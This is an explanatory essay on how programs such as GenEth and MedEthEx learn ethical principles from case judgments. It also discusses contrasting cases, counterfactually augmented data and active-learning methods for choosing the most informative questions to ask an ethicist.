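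Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, apply the method to Hal, an imaginary care-home robot, using six labelled observations for each of two rules. A resident named Carla asks Hal to take insulin for her from Dave, another resident. Hal learns that taking someone's insulin is unethical unless it knows that the person is not diabetic. The rule is sensibly cautious because missing information counts against taking the insulin. But the observations record only whether a person has insulin and whether that person is known not to be diabetic. They omit how urgently Carla needs the insulin and whether Dave has agreed, so the rule would allow Hal to take insulin from someone it knows is not diabetic, even if that person objects.

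The second rule forbids helping a resident go out if the resident has tested positive for COVID-19. In the only further case, which is imagined, Hal refuses to take a resident named Sara to the gym because she tested positive two days earlier. The learned rule requires the positive result and the outing to occur at the same time, so Hal would also need to know how long a result remains valid. Dyoub and colleagues plan to collect many more examples.

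Professional ethics boards have such collections. Bruce McLaren, a computer scientist, used engineering ethics cases in a program called SIROCCO. Each case describes in detail the events and the principles used to resolve it, which is far more information than three differentials and a verdict. Given a new case, SIROCCO searches for relevant earlier cases and principles. It retrieved relevant cases, though it did less well than an ethics review board given the same task. It doesn't determine what the engineer should do, because McLaren considers ethical problems too ill-defined for a program to decide. He leaves that decision to a person, who can use the retrieved cases to build an argument.

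## How can a program generate contrasting cases?

A contrasting case is an existing case with one or a few features changed to test whether the judgment changes. For example, MedEthEx's four cases would have been enough to determine every verdict if the cancer patient's treatment had offered no improvement in his quality of life. Thinking of this variant takes no ethical expertise. A program that holds the patient's scores could produce it by setting two of them to zero, though a person would still have to judge the result.

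GenEth, the Andersons' program for building principles in dialogue with an ethicist, partly automates the search for contrasting cases. It generates some of its training cases and can show the ethicist what kind of case to look for next.

### Six driving cases

The main published example is the car that can take control from its driver. Anderson and Anderson use six cases. The first two are the swerving driver and the drifting driver from the search described earlier. The differentials below are in favour of the right action and concern, in order, avoiding a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people.

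| Case | Situation | Should the car take control? | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The driver swerves around an object into a clear lane | No | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of his lane with nothing ahead | Yes | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | No | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4 | The driver, alone, starts to brake for a bale of hay, with a car close behind that will hit him if he brakes suddenly | Yes | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
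| 5 | The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | Yes | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6 | The driver is about to hit a person and hasn't begun to brake | Yes | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

Case 1 alone produces the principle Δautonomy ≥ −1, and adding Case 2 gives the two clauses found earlier:

(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

Case 3 adds two duties, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people, so GenEth extends every case from three numbers to five. The principle stays the same, because its first clause already covers the hospital driver and neither clause covers the reverse. But the first clause lets him keep control only because taking over would violate his autonomy. The hospital plays no part in this, so at this stage the principle would leave any speeding driver in control.

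Case 4 forces a change. The ethicist needs a wider scale for collisions and harm, from −2 to 2. The first clause wrongly covers the reverse of the case, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), so the program raises the bound on harm avoided to −3, which is just enough to exclude it. Neither old clause covers Case 4 itself, so the program also opens a third:

Δlane ≥ 1, or (Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δharm avoided ≥ −3), or Δcollision avoided ≥ 1

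The new clause uses collisions, where the two actions differ by one point, rather than harm to people, where they differ by four. A clause requiring Δharm avoided ≥ 1 would have fitted the four cases equally well. Because the clause uses collisions instead, the four-case principle wrongly leaves the driver in control in Case 6, where he is about to run someone over. Leaving him in control is two points worse on harm, and the middle clause allows up to three. The principle also leaves the reckless speeder in Case 5 alone.

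Adding those two cases repairs both verdicts and gives a principle with five clauses. The car's action is preferable if any one of them holds, and the same goes for leaving the driver in control:

- Δlane ≥ 1
- Δcollision avoided ≥ 1
- Δharm avoided ≥ 1
- Δspeed limit ≥ 1 and Δharm avoided ≥ −1
- Δlane, Δautonomy, Δspeed limit and Δharm avoided are all at least −1

Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot represent everything an assisted-driving system would do. The trace gives some idea of how much the principle depends on which cases the ethicist enters. If the ethicist had stopped after four cases, the principle would still have been complete and consistent, and nothing in the search would have led the ethicist to consider the pedestrian.

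### What GenEth makes and what it asks for

The negative cases are the only ones GenEth makes without help, which it does by swapping two actions. The swap adds no human judgment and doesn't change the situation, so the driver is still drifting and the road is still clear.

The reversed cases also don't include ties, an important kind of example in which two actions satisfy a duty equally. If a principle has one duty and a lower bound of −1, a tie meets the bound with a differential of 0, so each action comes out preferable to the other. In an earlier paper on GenEth, Anderson and Anderson treat ties as further negative cases, which raise the bound to 1. Swapping the actions can't create a tie from a nonzero differential, because it only changes the sign.

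Contradiction between cases is a second source of change. The same paper shows this in a dialogue about the medication-reminding robot, where GenEth starts with no features or duties. The ethicist first enters a case in which a patient will be harmed without his medication and the robot should notify the overseer. GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm, then requests a case in which *not* notifying is right. The ethicist enters the case of the patient who is refusing a small comfort.

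The only feature of that case so far is benefit, which the right action lacks, so GenEth infers a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this duty and the program reverses it, but then no duty favours the right action. GenEth checks for this because an action can't be preferable if it does no better in any respect, and it prompts the ethicist for another feature. The ethicist adds respect for autonomy and goes back to score the first patient on it too.

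In the next case, a patient refuses a considerable benefit, the disappearance of his debilitating symptoms. The robot should notify, but on a scale from −1 to 1 this case has the same numbers as the case of the patient who refuses a small comfort. GenEth detects the contradiction and prompts the ethicist to change a verdict or find a difference between the cases. The ethicist widens the scale for benefit to run from −2 to 2, which gives the two cases different numbers.

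The last patient fails to respond rather than refusing. The ethicist judges that the robot should notify the overseer, but the numbers again match those of the patient who declined a small comfort. This time the ethicist adds a new feature, interaction, and the search produces a separate clause under which Δinteraction ≥ 1 is sufficient for notifying.

The ethicist could also have resolved the contradiction by deciding that a silent patient hasn't exercised his autonomy and scoring both actions 0 on that duty. The search would then have had to produce a rule under which a small benefit is enough when autonomy is not at stake, with no special clause for silence. GenEth can establish that there must be a difference between two cases, but identifying the difference takes an ethical judgment, and the rule's verdicts on other patients depend on that judgment.

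The program's help function requests a case where the opposite action is right, one that contradicts an existing case, or one that involves a duty or combination of duties missing from the principle. In the dialogue, no clause included the duty to maximise benefit, so GenEth requested a case in which the right action does better on that duty. In response, the ethicist thought up the patient with the considerable benefit and his symptoms, scored the two actions and decided which was right.

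So the help function specifies the contrast automatically, and a person comes up with the case. This is sensible when cases need a believable story, but the specification is loose. "A case where benefit favours the right action" fits many patients, and the ethicist may well think of an easy case.

### Asking five ethicists

To evaluate GenEth's principles, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists an Ethical Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the system's. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the system.

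One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed 95 times out of 112, or 85%. The lowest individual score was 75%.

A more serious problem is that about 60% of the questions were training cases. A complete and consistent principle must match its own labels on those cases, so the ethicists' answers to them test whether other ethicists agree with the labels. That matters because the method relies heavily on consensus, but it doesn't test whether the principle generalises. Only 11 questions were new, so the four outside ethicists gave just 44 answers to new questions. Anderson and Anderson don't report a separate agreement rate for those 44 answers. The overall result is compatible with any rate from 61% to 100%, compared with about 50% for guessing between two actions.

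The new driving questions happen to be contrasting cases. One is Case 5 with the driver only mildly over the limit, and the other is Case 4 without the car behind. If mild speeding gets the same scores as the speeding on the way to hospital, its differentials in favour of taking control are (0, 0, −2, 2, 0), which satisfy the clause on speed, so the car would take control from a driver who was slightly too fast. This seems heavy-handed, although most of the ethicists evidently accepted the system's answer, whatever scores it used.

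Anderson and Anderson think they could improve the agreement by rewording the questions to emphasize the ethically relevant features more. Agreement probably would improve, but partly because the questions would be easier. A robot on the ward doesn't get a description written to highlight the three duties in its rule. And two new questions about driving can't establish much about a space with five duties, particularly when the people who built the principle also chose the questions.

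### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers were teaching programs with small contrasts long before GenEth. Around 1970, Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of toy blocks. A teacher showed it an arch, made of two uprights supporting a third block, and then "near misses", Winston's term for structures that failed to be arches because of one small difference. When shown a near miss whose uprights touched, the program learned that the gap between them was essential. A heap of blocks isn't an arch, but it differs from one in so many ways that the program couldn't identify which differences mattered.

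By this standard the reversed cases in GenEth are poor teachers. Reversing Case 2 gives (0, −2, 2, 0, 0), which flips lane-keeping and autonomy together, so the search could exclude it by raising either bound. The six driving cases contain much better contrasts, whether or not the Andersons planned them. They are easier to see if every differential is written as taking control minus leaving the driver in control:

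| Case | Differentials for taking control | Changed from Case 1 | Take control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, −2, 0, 0) | | No |
| 2 | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) | Lane | Yes |
| 5 | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) | Speed limit | Yes |
| 6 | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) | Harm to people | Yes |

Each of the last three cases differs from Case 1 in a single number, and each reverses the verdict. This is why the principle has separate clauses for lane-keeping, speeding and harm. The learner receives only the numbers, not the stories, which look less alike (one has an object in the road, another a pedestrian).

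In the 1980s, Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a legal argument program that generated contrasting cases in trade-secret law. Lawyers and law professors often test a claim by changing the facts, such as by asking what would happen if the company had told ten outsiders about its secret process instead of one. HYPO represented such facts as dimensions, each with a known direction. Telling more outsiders, for instance, weakens the company's claim to have a secret. The program could take a real case and move it along a dimension to make it weaker, stronger or extreme. HYPO used the resulting cases to explore arguments and did not learn a rule from them, but the same procedure can easily be applied to duty scores, which also have a direction.

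### Two variants of the drifting driver

Case 2 is a good starting point. GenEth scores it (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) if the car takes control and (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) if it doesn't. Both actions avoid a collision. Taking control would keep the car in its lane, which the driver is failing to do, but it would violate the driver's autonomy. A generator could proceed as follows.

1. Copy both actions and choose one score to change. Here it is the driver's own lane-keeping, currently −1.
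2. Raise that score to 1 and leave the other nine alone. The driver now stays in his lane.
3. Subtract again. Taking control now has the differentials (0, 0, −2, 0, 0).
4. Compare the result with the existing cases. It is identical to Case 1 seen from the side of taking control, so the answer is already known: the car should leave him alone.

The verdict has changed, so lane-keeping made the difference in Case 2. But the learner gains nothing from this variant, because its numbers were already in the training set.

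For the second variant, the generator raises the same score by one point, from −1 to 0. This might describe a driver who keeps touching the line without crossing it. Strictly, 0 means that a duty is not at stake, so an ethicist might prefer to widen the scale. Taking control now gives (0, 1, −2, 0, 0), which satisfies the clause Δlane ≥ 1. Leaving the driver in control gives (0, −1, 2, 0, 0), which satisfies the last of the five clauses. Each action is therefore preferable to the other, and no training case settles which is right.

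Either answer from an ethicist would change the rule. If the answer is that the car should leave the driver alone, the program has to raise the bound in the lane clause from 1 to 2. If the answer is that the car should take over, the program has to raise the bound on lane-keeping in the last clause from −1 to 0. The first variant shows that lane-keeping matters, and the second tests how much of it is enough to override the driver.

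A program can easily go through all the variants of this kind. The six cases score collisions, speed and harm from −2 to 2, and lane-keeping and autonomy from −1 to 1, so there are 32 ways to change one of the ten scores in Case 2. Many of these changes give the same result when the program subtracts one action's scores from the other's, leaving 18 distinct sets of differentials. Nine of them strengthen the argument for taking control, which was already right, and one repeats Case 1. A person would have to judge the other eight, because the current principle makes each action preferable to the other. These eight are the case of the driver who touches the line and seven cases that set lane-keeping against another duty in a way that none of the six training cases does.

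Producing the numbers is therefore easy, and a simple filter removes more than half of them. Turning the rest into stories is harder. Suppose the program lowers the collision score for taking control, so that steering the car back into its lane would cause a collision. The natural way to write this is to put an obstacle in the lane. But the obstacle also explains why the driver left the lane, so a reader may now think he is competent rather than drowsy or drunk. The program changed one score, but the ethicist judging the story sees two or three differences. If the ethicist then says "leave him in control", it isn't clear which difference led to that answer.

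### Killing, letting die and a neural network

A fixed sentence pattern keeps such side effects under control but makes the stories very thin. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, used one to train a neural network on moral cases. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) describes cases in which Jack kills Jill or allows her to die, or Jill does the same to Jack. Any motives and consequences come after the act. "Jill kills Jack to make money" is impermissible, but Jill may kill Jack in self-defence and to protect the innocent, if many innocent lives are saved.

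With a pattern like this, a program can replace one phrase and leave the rest unchanged. It can also swap Jack and Jill, which should make no difference.

Guarini is interested in a contrast from the debate about abortion. In a 1971 thought experiment, the philosopher Judith Thomson imagined that you wake up connected to a violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson compared this with pregnancy resulting from rape. Some people think that disconnecting yourself is permissible because it only lets the violinist die, but that abortion is impermissible because it kills. Guarini trained the network to reproduce these views by classifying an act as permissible if someone allows another person to die and is freed from an imposed burden, but as impermissible if the word is "kills" instead.

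The network processes the phrases one at a time and builds an internal representation of the whole case in 24 units. Guarini compared these representations across the 326 training and test cases. In one case, a killing freed Jill from an imposed burden, nine months in bed and an invasion of privacy. The network classified it as impermissible, as Guarini had trained it to. But its internal representation was closer to those of the permissible cases than to those of the impermissible ones, on a measure of distance that accounts for how spread out each group is.

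Guarini's explanation is that the other features still count towards permissibility, although killing outweighs them in the final answer. Many of the permissible cases in training had the same features. He suggests that something similar could happen in people who are surprised by Thomson's argument and change their minds. They had classified the two cases differently, but find them alike on reflection.

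GenEth would not flag these two cases as a contradiction, because they are only similar, and judging them differently is not logically inconsistent. Guarini thinks it would be incoherent to accept that two cases are morally similar but treat them differently without offering a relevant difference. A system that measured similarity could prompt the user for that difference earlier than GenEth does, before the two cases have identical encodings. But the network's measure of similarity comes from the labels it was trained on, so it is weak evidence about which cases really are alike. The network also represents a very small, artificial world, as Guarini recognises when he calls the network toy-like.

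### Why one contrast may not settle a feature's weight

Philosophers have used contrasting cases for much longer than programmers have, and have found a serious difficulty with them. In the best-known pair, by James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and does nothing to save him. The cases are alike except that Smith kills his cousin and Jones lets his die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Rachels invites us to agree that Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

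Shelly Kagan calls this approach the contrast strategy and rejects such inferences. In *The additive fallacy* (1988), he argues against the assumption that if a factor matters morally, changing it while holding everything else constant must always change the moral status of the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kagan traces this to a further assumption, that an act's status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. If factors can interact, the distinction between killing and letting die might make no moral difference when both men are as malicious as Smith and Jones, but a great deal of difference when both are doctors.

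The objection applies whether or not the contrast changes the verdict. A feature can be relevant even if changing it leaves the verdict the same, and a feature that reverses the verdict in one case may not be decisive in others.

GenEth's rule language can express interactions, and the driving principle contains one. If taking control in Case 1 had a two-point advantage on the speed limit, the verdict would change to taking over. But if taking over were also two points worse for someone's safety, as it is for the passenger on the way to hospital, the same advantage would no longer justify it, because the clause on speed requires Δharm avoided ≥ −1.

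But the search found that exception only because Case 3 was in the training set, which has no such case for lane-keeping. The contrast between Cases 1 and 2 shows that lane-keeping can override the driver's autonomy when nothing else is at stake, but the program derives a clause that makes lane-keeping sufficient whatever else is at stake. Rachels assumed only that a factor's weight stays the same from case to case. GenEth's default is stronger, since no amount of harm on the other side can cancel the clause.

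The obvious remedy is to repeat the contrast against different backgrounds, but the number of backgrounds grows quickly with the number of duties. Even if each of the other four driving duties could only favour taking control, oppose it or be neutral, there would be 3⁴, or 81, combinations in which to test lane-keeping. If lane-keeping is enough on its own to decide the case, it is still enough when other duties agree with it. Many of the combinations are therefore easy, and the difficult ones are those where the duties conflict.

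Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy would object even to a set of 81 contrasts, because they reject all general moral standards. They reject even the modest kind, under which a feature always counts in the same direction but can be outweighed by others. HYPO's dimensions and GenEth's duties both assume standards of this kind. Guarini interprets his network as supporting them, because he could explain the positions of the cases in terms of features that contribute even when outweighed. This is suggestive, but a network trained on one philosopher's consistent labels was likely to learn consistent contributions anyway.

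### Edited examples in language data

The largest experiments on contrasting training cases are about ordinary text classification, where researchers can afford thousands of cases. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to reverse the verdict of film reviews with as few changes as possible. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the edited reviews did badly on the other set, while those trained on both did well on both. They were also less sensitive to irrelevant clues such as the film's genre, which the editors left unchanged when they reversed the verdict.

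A word that appears in both versions of a review can't explain why one is positive and the other negative. Winston wanted a near miss to have this effect.

Later results were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on a mixture of original and edited examples generalised no better than models trained on the same amount of unedited data, and they did worse on some difficult test examples. Comparing equal amounts of data is relevant to anyone who can collect only a limited number of human judgments, because each edited case uses a judgment that could have gone to a new one.

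Joshi and He (2022) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Editors tend to reverse a label in a few convenient ways, such as adding a negation. The model correctly learns that negation matters, but it may then fail to learn equally important features that nobody edited. Edits can even strengthen a misleading correlation already in the data. Joshi and He conclude that the edits need to be more diverse.

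These are statistical models trained on large amounts of text, so the results don't transfer directly to a program that learns five clauses from six cases. Still, the driving cases also leave a feature unedited, because taking control lowers autonomy by exactly two points in all six. The ethicist varied how badly the driver was behaving but not how drastically the car would intervene, and four of the five clauses set no bound on autonomy. If the car could respond to drifting by locking the driver out for the rest of the journey, an ethicist might widen the scale and score that four points worse for autonomy than leaving him in control. The differentials would be (0, 2, −4, 0, 0), and the program would still approve the lockout under the lane clause.

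## How does a learner pick the most informative case to ask about?

Changing one score at a time in a single driving case produced eight variants for a person to judge. A few dozen cases would produce hundreds, too many to expect an ethicist to judge. A learner that makes active queries therefore has to rank the candidate cases and start with the one whose answer should eliminate the most rules.

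### Four rules and two questions

The rules that fit every answer so far make up the *version space*. It starts as the whole hypothesis space and shrinks as answers come in. For a small example, take patients whose refusal of treatment is not fully autonomous, and suppose that four rules remain, all equally likely:

- H1: try again if the treatment would prevent any harm.
- H2: try again if it would prevent any harm or significantly improve the patient's quality of life (the rule MedEthEx learned).
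- H3: always try again.
- H4: try again only if the treatment would prevent severe harm.

| What the treatment would do | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | Information from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again | Try again | 0 bits |
| Prevent some harm | Try again | Try again | Try again | Accept | 0.81 bits |
| Prevent no harm, bring a significant improvement | Accept | Try again | Try again | Accept | 1 bit |
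| Prevent no harm, bring some improvement or none | Accept | Accept | Try again | Accept | 0.81 bits |

Asking about severe harm would waste the ethicist's time, because the learner can already predict the answer. *Activized Learning* (2011), a paper on the theory of active learning, defines the *region of disagreement* as the cases on which at least two remaining rules give different verdicts. Outside that region, the learner can infer the answer, as long as the correct rule is one of those remaining.

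The patient with the growth on his face is a better first choice than a patient facing some harm. His treatment would prevent no harm but improve his life significantly, so either answer eliminates two rules. If the ethicist would try again, H2 and H3 remain, and the patient with the mild virus separates them. If she would accept the refusal, H1 and H4 remain, and a patient facing some harm separates them. Asking about that patient first might identify H4 immediately, but three times out of four it would eliminate only H4 and leave three rules.

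Two questions are therefore always enough if the learner waits for the first answer before choosing the second. No fixed pair of questions would identify all four rules. A learner that asked about the nine combinations of harm and benefit in random order would need 4.3 questions on average.

Hocquette and Muggleton (2018), in *How Much Can Experimental Cost Be Reduced in Active Learning*, credit a 1978 thesis by Tom Mitchell with the idea of splitting the version space in half. If every question halves the number of remaining rules, ten questions can single out one rule from about a thousand, and twenty can do so from about a million.

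### Measuring what an answer is worth

Most questions don't split the rules evenly, and some rules are more plausible than others. *Entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, accounts for both. If the rules have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is −Σ p log₂ p. Four equally likely rules have an entropy of 2 bits, and if one rule is certain, the entropy is 0.

The *expected information gain* of a case is the amount by which the answer should reduce this entropy:

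Gain(x) = Ent(θ | D) − E_y[Ent(θ | y, x, D)]

Here θ is the unknown rule, D is the set of answers so far, x is the case and y is the person's answer. The second term averages over the possible answers because the learner has to choose the case before it sees the answer.

For a patient facing some harm, "try again" has a probability of 3/4 and would leave three rules, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. "Accept" has a probability of 1/4 and would leave only H4. The expected gain is 2 − (3/4 × 1.58 + 1/4 × 0) = 0.81 bits. For the patient with the facial growth, either answer leaves two rules and 1 bit of entropy, so the gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, the most that any yes-or-no answer can give.

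The most informative case depends on how probable the learner thinks each rule is. If it gave H3 a 50% chance and divided the rest equally among the other rules, asking about the patient with the virus would yield one bit of information on average, and asking about the patient with the growth would yield only 0.92. Hocquette and Muggleton's learner gives simpler rules a higher starting probability, so it will tend to ask first about cases on which the simple rules disagree.

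Whatever the strategy, the average number of yes-or-no questions also can't be lower than the entropy at the start. MedEthEx used four cases to narrow down 175 possible rules. If those rules were all equally likely, a learner would need at least 7.45 questions on average to find the right one.

Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so learners usually pick the best next question, then pick again after each answer. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) cites results showing that this one-step approach can be close to optimal.

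### Asking where the models disagree

The formula for information gain becomes awkward when the learner has a continuous range of possible models instead of four rules. It would have to update its beliefs for every possible answer to every candidate question, then measure the entropy of a complicated distribution each time. Houlsby and colleagues rearranged the formula to avoid this:

Gain(x) = Ent(y | x, D) − E_θ[Ent(y | x, θ)]

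The value is the same, but both terms now measure uncertainty about the answer, which can be only one of two options. The first term is high when the learner as a whole can't predict the person's answer, and the second is low when each model predicts it confidently. A case scores well on both only if the models are confident but disagree, so Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

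The second term is zero if the ethicist never makes mistakes, because each of H1 to H4 gives a definite verdict. If the ethicist gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the second term is 0.47 bits for every case. Asking about the patient with the growth then gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information. Asking about a patient facing some harm gives 0.41 bits, and asking about one facing severe harm still gives none. Two answers that would have identified H2 with certainty now leave it with a probability of 75%.

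The second term also keeps the learner from repeatedly asking about dilemmas whose answers nobody can predict. If every model gives a 50% chance of either answer, both terms are at their maximum and the gain is zero. Houlsby and colleagues discuss an older method, maximum entropy sampling, which leaves out the second term. In some demonstrations of this kind of method on classification problems, the learner kept asking about the same uncertain region. An ethical learner could similarly use all its questions on a dilemma that divides ethicists evenly, even though their answers would not help it learn which rule is right.

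Houlsby and colleagues adapted BALD to choices between two items, which is the form an ethical training case takes. Their model gives each item a hidden score and predicts the preference from the difference between the scores, allowing for noise. The probability of preferring A to B and the probability of preferring B to A therefore always add up to 1. Some of GenEth's principles, by contrast, make each of two actions preferable to the other. But a model of hidden scores has no clauses that a designer could trace a decision back to.

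### Questions about cases and questions about rules

In all these methods, the learner asks a person for a verdict on a particular case. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, called this a *membership query* and compared it with several other kinds, most importantly the *equivalence query*. Here the learner proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample.

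Angluin's example is learning when one poker hand beats another, which has the same structure as learning when one action is better than another. In a membership query, the learner might ask whether a particular hand with a pair of twos beats one with a pair of jacks. In an equivalence query, the learner might ask whether the first hand wins exactly when it contains two or three cards of equal value. That rule is wrong, and the twos and jacks are a counterexample because the first hand contains a pair but loses.

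A poker player could answer both kinds of query. An ethicist can answer membership queries and may well think of a counterexample to a bad principle, but her "yes" to a complete principle is much less reliable. To be sure of it, she would have to know how to weigh the duties in every case, which Ross could not explain. Angluin thinks it may be unreasonable to expect correct answers to equivalence queries from experts in any field.

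Her substitute is to test the proposed rule on random cases. If a rule gives the wrong verdict in 10% of the cases that come up, its chance of passing 30 random tests is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. It takes about 300 tests to catch, with similar confidence, a rule that is wrong in 1% of cases. This testing takes a lot of ethicists' time and could still miss a dangerous but very rare error.

The two kinds of query work well together. Angluin showed that a learner that can use both can efficiently find rules made of "and" and "or" without any "not". GenEth's principles are close to this form. The following exchange uses the same idea to find H2:

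1. The learner proposes never trying again. The ethicist objects with a patient whose treatment would prevent some harm and significantly improve his life.
2. The learner removes the harm and asks again. The answer is still "try again".
3. It reduces the improvement from significant to slight. The answer changes to "accept", so a significant improvement is sufficient and a slight one isn't.
4. The learner proposes trying again only for a significant improvement. The ethicist objects with a patient whose treatment would prevent some harm without improving his life.
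5. The learner removes the harm, and the answer changes to "accept". Any harm is therefore sufficient too.
6. The learner proposes a rule with both clauses, and the ethicist confirms it.

Steps 2, 3 and 5 are contrasting cases, chosen to find the exact bounds of a clause. The method assumes that higher stakes never make trying again less justified, so one answer settles several cases. Without this kind of assumption, choosing questions carefully may hardly help. Suppose the worker should accept the refusal in all but one of eighteen situations, and the learner doesn't know which one is the exception. Each "accept" eliminates only one candidate, so finding the exception could take seventeen questions. Angluin proves a general version of this result.

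A question could also cover a whole class of cases, such as "Is it ever right to press a patient whose refusal is fully autonomous?" A "no" would settle nine situations at once. Angluin suggests such questions for domains where individual cases are hard to produce. But to answer this one, the ethicist has to judge a general principle, and the reason for starting from cases was that people are supposed to judge those more reliably.

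### Real cases or constructed ones

Angluin gives an X-ray as an example of a case that is hard to produce. A program may be able to choose which features to ask about but unable to generate a convincing image of a tumour that has them. The same difficulty arises when a program turns a set of duty scores into a story.

A learner can choose its questions from a pool of existing cases. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) does this for agents that learn from human preferences. The learner has a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and asks a person which of two recordings is better. It picks the pair with the highest expected information gain, or the pair for which predictions differ most between several versions of its model. It doesn't have to generate new behaviour, so everything the person sees has really happened.

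A hospital's records of difficult decisions could serve as a pool in the same way, and the ethicist would read each patient's full history instead of three scores. But the learner can only choose from the cases in the pool. If one possible case in a hundred makes an excellent question, a random pool of 150 cases has a 78% chance of containing at least one, and a pool of 20 has an 18% chance. Hospital records also aren't a random sample, since they mostly contain cases that somebody found worth recording.

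A learner that constructs its own cases can ask about any combination of scores. Hocquette and Muggleton warn that people may not be able to interpret the resulting cases. They used a pool in their experiments and left constructed cases to future work.

The learner can calculate how much information it loses by choosing from a pool instead of constructing a case. For H1 to H4, the cases of the patients with the virus, the cancer and the facial growth cover every question it could need to ask, so constructing a fourth would add nothing. If the best case in the pool would provide 0.1 bits and a constructed case would provide 0.9, it would make sense to have someone write the new case and check that it was believable.

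### How many questions active learning has saved

Hocquette and Muggleton tested active learning in an ILP system on two artificial problems. In one, the system learned grammars, which are rules for accepting strings of zeros and ones, such as "accept the string if the number of zeros is even". In the other, it learned how a bee finds pollen. Other bees perform a "waggle dance" that indicates the direction of a flower. If a bee sees a dance pointing right, flies right and finds pollen, it may be following the dance, or it may always fly right. Watching the bee when the flower is on the left will rule out one of these explanations.

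Before each question, the system sampled a set of rules that fitted the answers so far and chose the case that divided those rules most evenly. For comparison, a second version chose its cases at random.

| Task | Accuracy reached | Chosen questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammars | 75% | 5 | 12 |
| Grammars | 80% | 7 | 15 |
| Grammars | 85% | 11 | 22 |
| Bee | 80% | 2 | 3 |
| Bee | 90% | 3 | 6 |

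Choosing which cases to ask about roughly halved the number of questions. This reduction is useful but modest compared with finding one rule among a million in twenty questions, because even the best available case usually divided the remaining rules unevenly. The conditions were also favourable, since a program that already had the correct rule supplied all the answers.

The Robot Scientist, the best-known ILP system to choose its own questions, experimented on yeast to work out which enzyme each of several genes produces. In each experiment, the robot took a strain of yeast with one gene removed, added selected nutrients and measured whether the yeast grew. Each result eliminated some of the possible links between genes and enzymes. *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) explains that the program tried to minimise the total expected cost of its experiments, including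 both the price of the next experiment and the cost of separating the hypotheses that would remain.

*Combining inductive logic programming, active learning and robotics* (Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, 2001) reports simulations in which this method took 4 days to reach 80% accuracy, compared with 6 days for random experiments and 10 for always choosing the cheapest experiment. The cheapest-first strategy cost less in total, but it lost that advantage in experiments with real yeast. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King and colleagues, 2004) reports that the robot's method cost a third as much as cheapest-first and a hundredth as much as random selection. The paper also reports that the method did as well as the best human scientists who tried the same task, even though about 25% of the robot's growth measurements were noise.

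The savings in money were much larger than the savings in time because the nutrients varied enormously in price, so avoiding a few expensive experiments saved a lot. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, a web page about the project, lists relative costs from 10 to 9,375. Ethical questions also vary in how much time they take, though less widely. If a question worth 1 bit takes an ethicist ten minutes to read and one worth 0.81 bits takes her two, the learner should probably ask the shorter one.

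In *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to a model of the bacterium *E. coli* with 1,515 genes. They deleted known gene functions from the model and had their program recover them. When the program chose the experiments, the optional nutrients cost 90% less than when experiments were chosen at random. *Active learning of digenic functions with boolean matrix logic programming* (Ai, 2024) reports a 90% reduction in the training examples needed to learn how a pair of genes interacts. So far the program has learned only from simulated experiments.

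In all of these ILP studies, the answers came from yeast experiments, a simulation or a program that had been given the rule. None used a person's judgments, about ethics or anything else. GenEth does question an ethicist, but it doesn't calculate which case would be most informative.

### What the learner will never ask

The Robot Scientist had only nine of the pathway's 22 nutrients, so for five of the eight genes it studied, it couldn't run the experiments needed to narrow the possible enzymes to one. The robot could still list the hypotheses that remained. A learner whose hypotheses never included the correct rule is worse off, because it can eliminate all but one and still be wrong.

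The two-question procedure for H1 to H4 has four possible pairs of answers, and each pair leads to exactly one rule. If an ethicist rejects all four rules, the procedure will still assign her one of them, and her answers will not show that anything is wrong. The procedure is efficient because it has no redundant questions, but a redundant question could have exposed the mistake.

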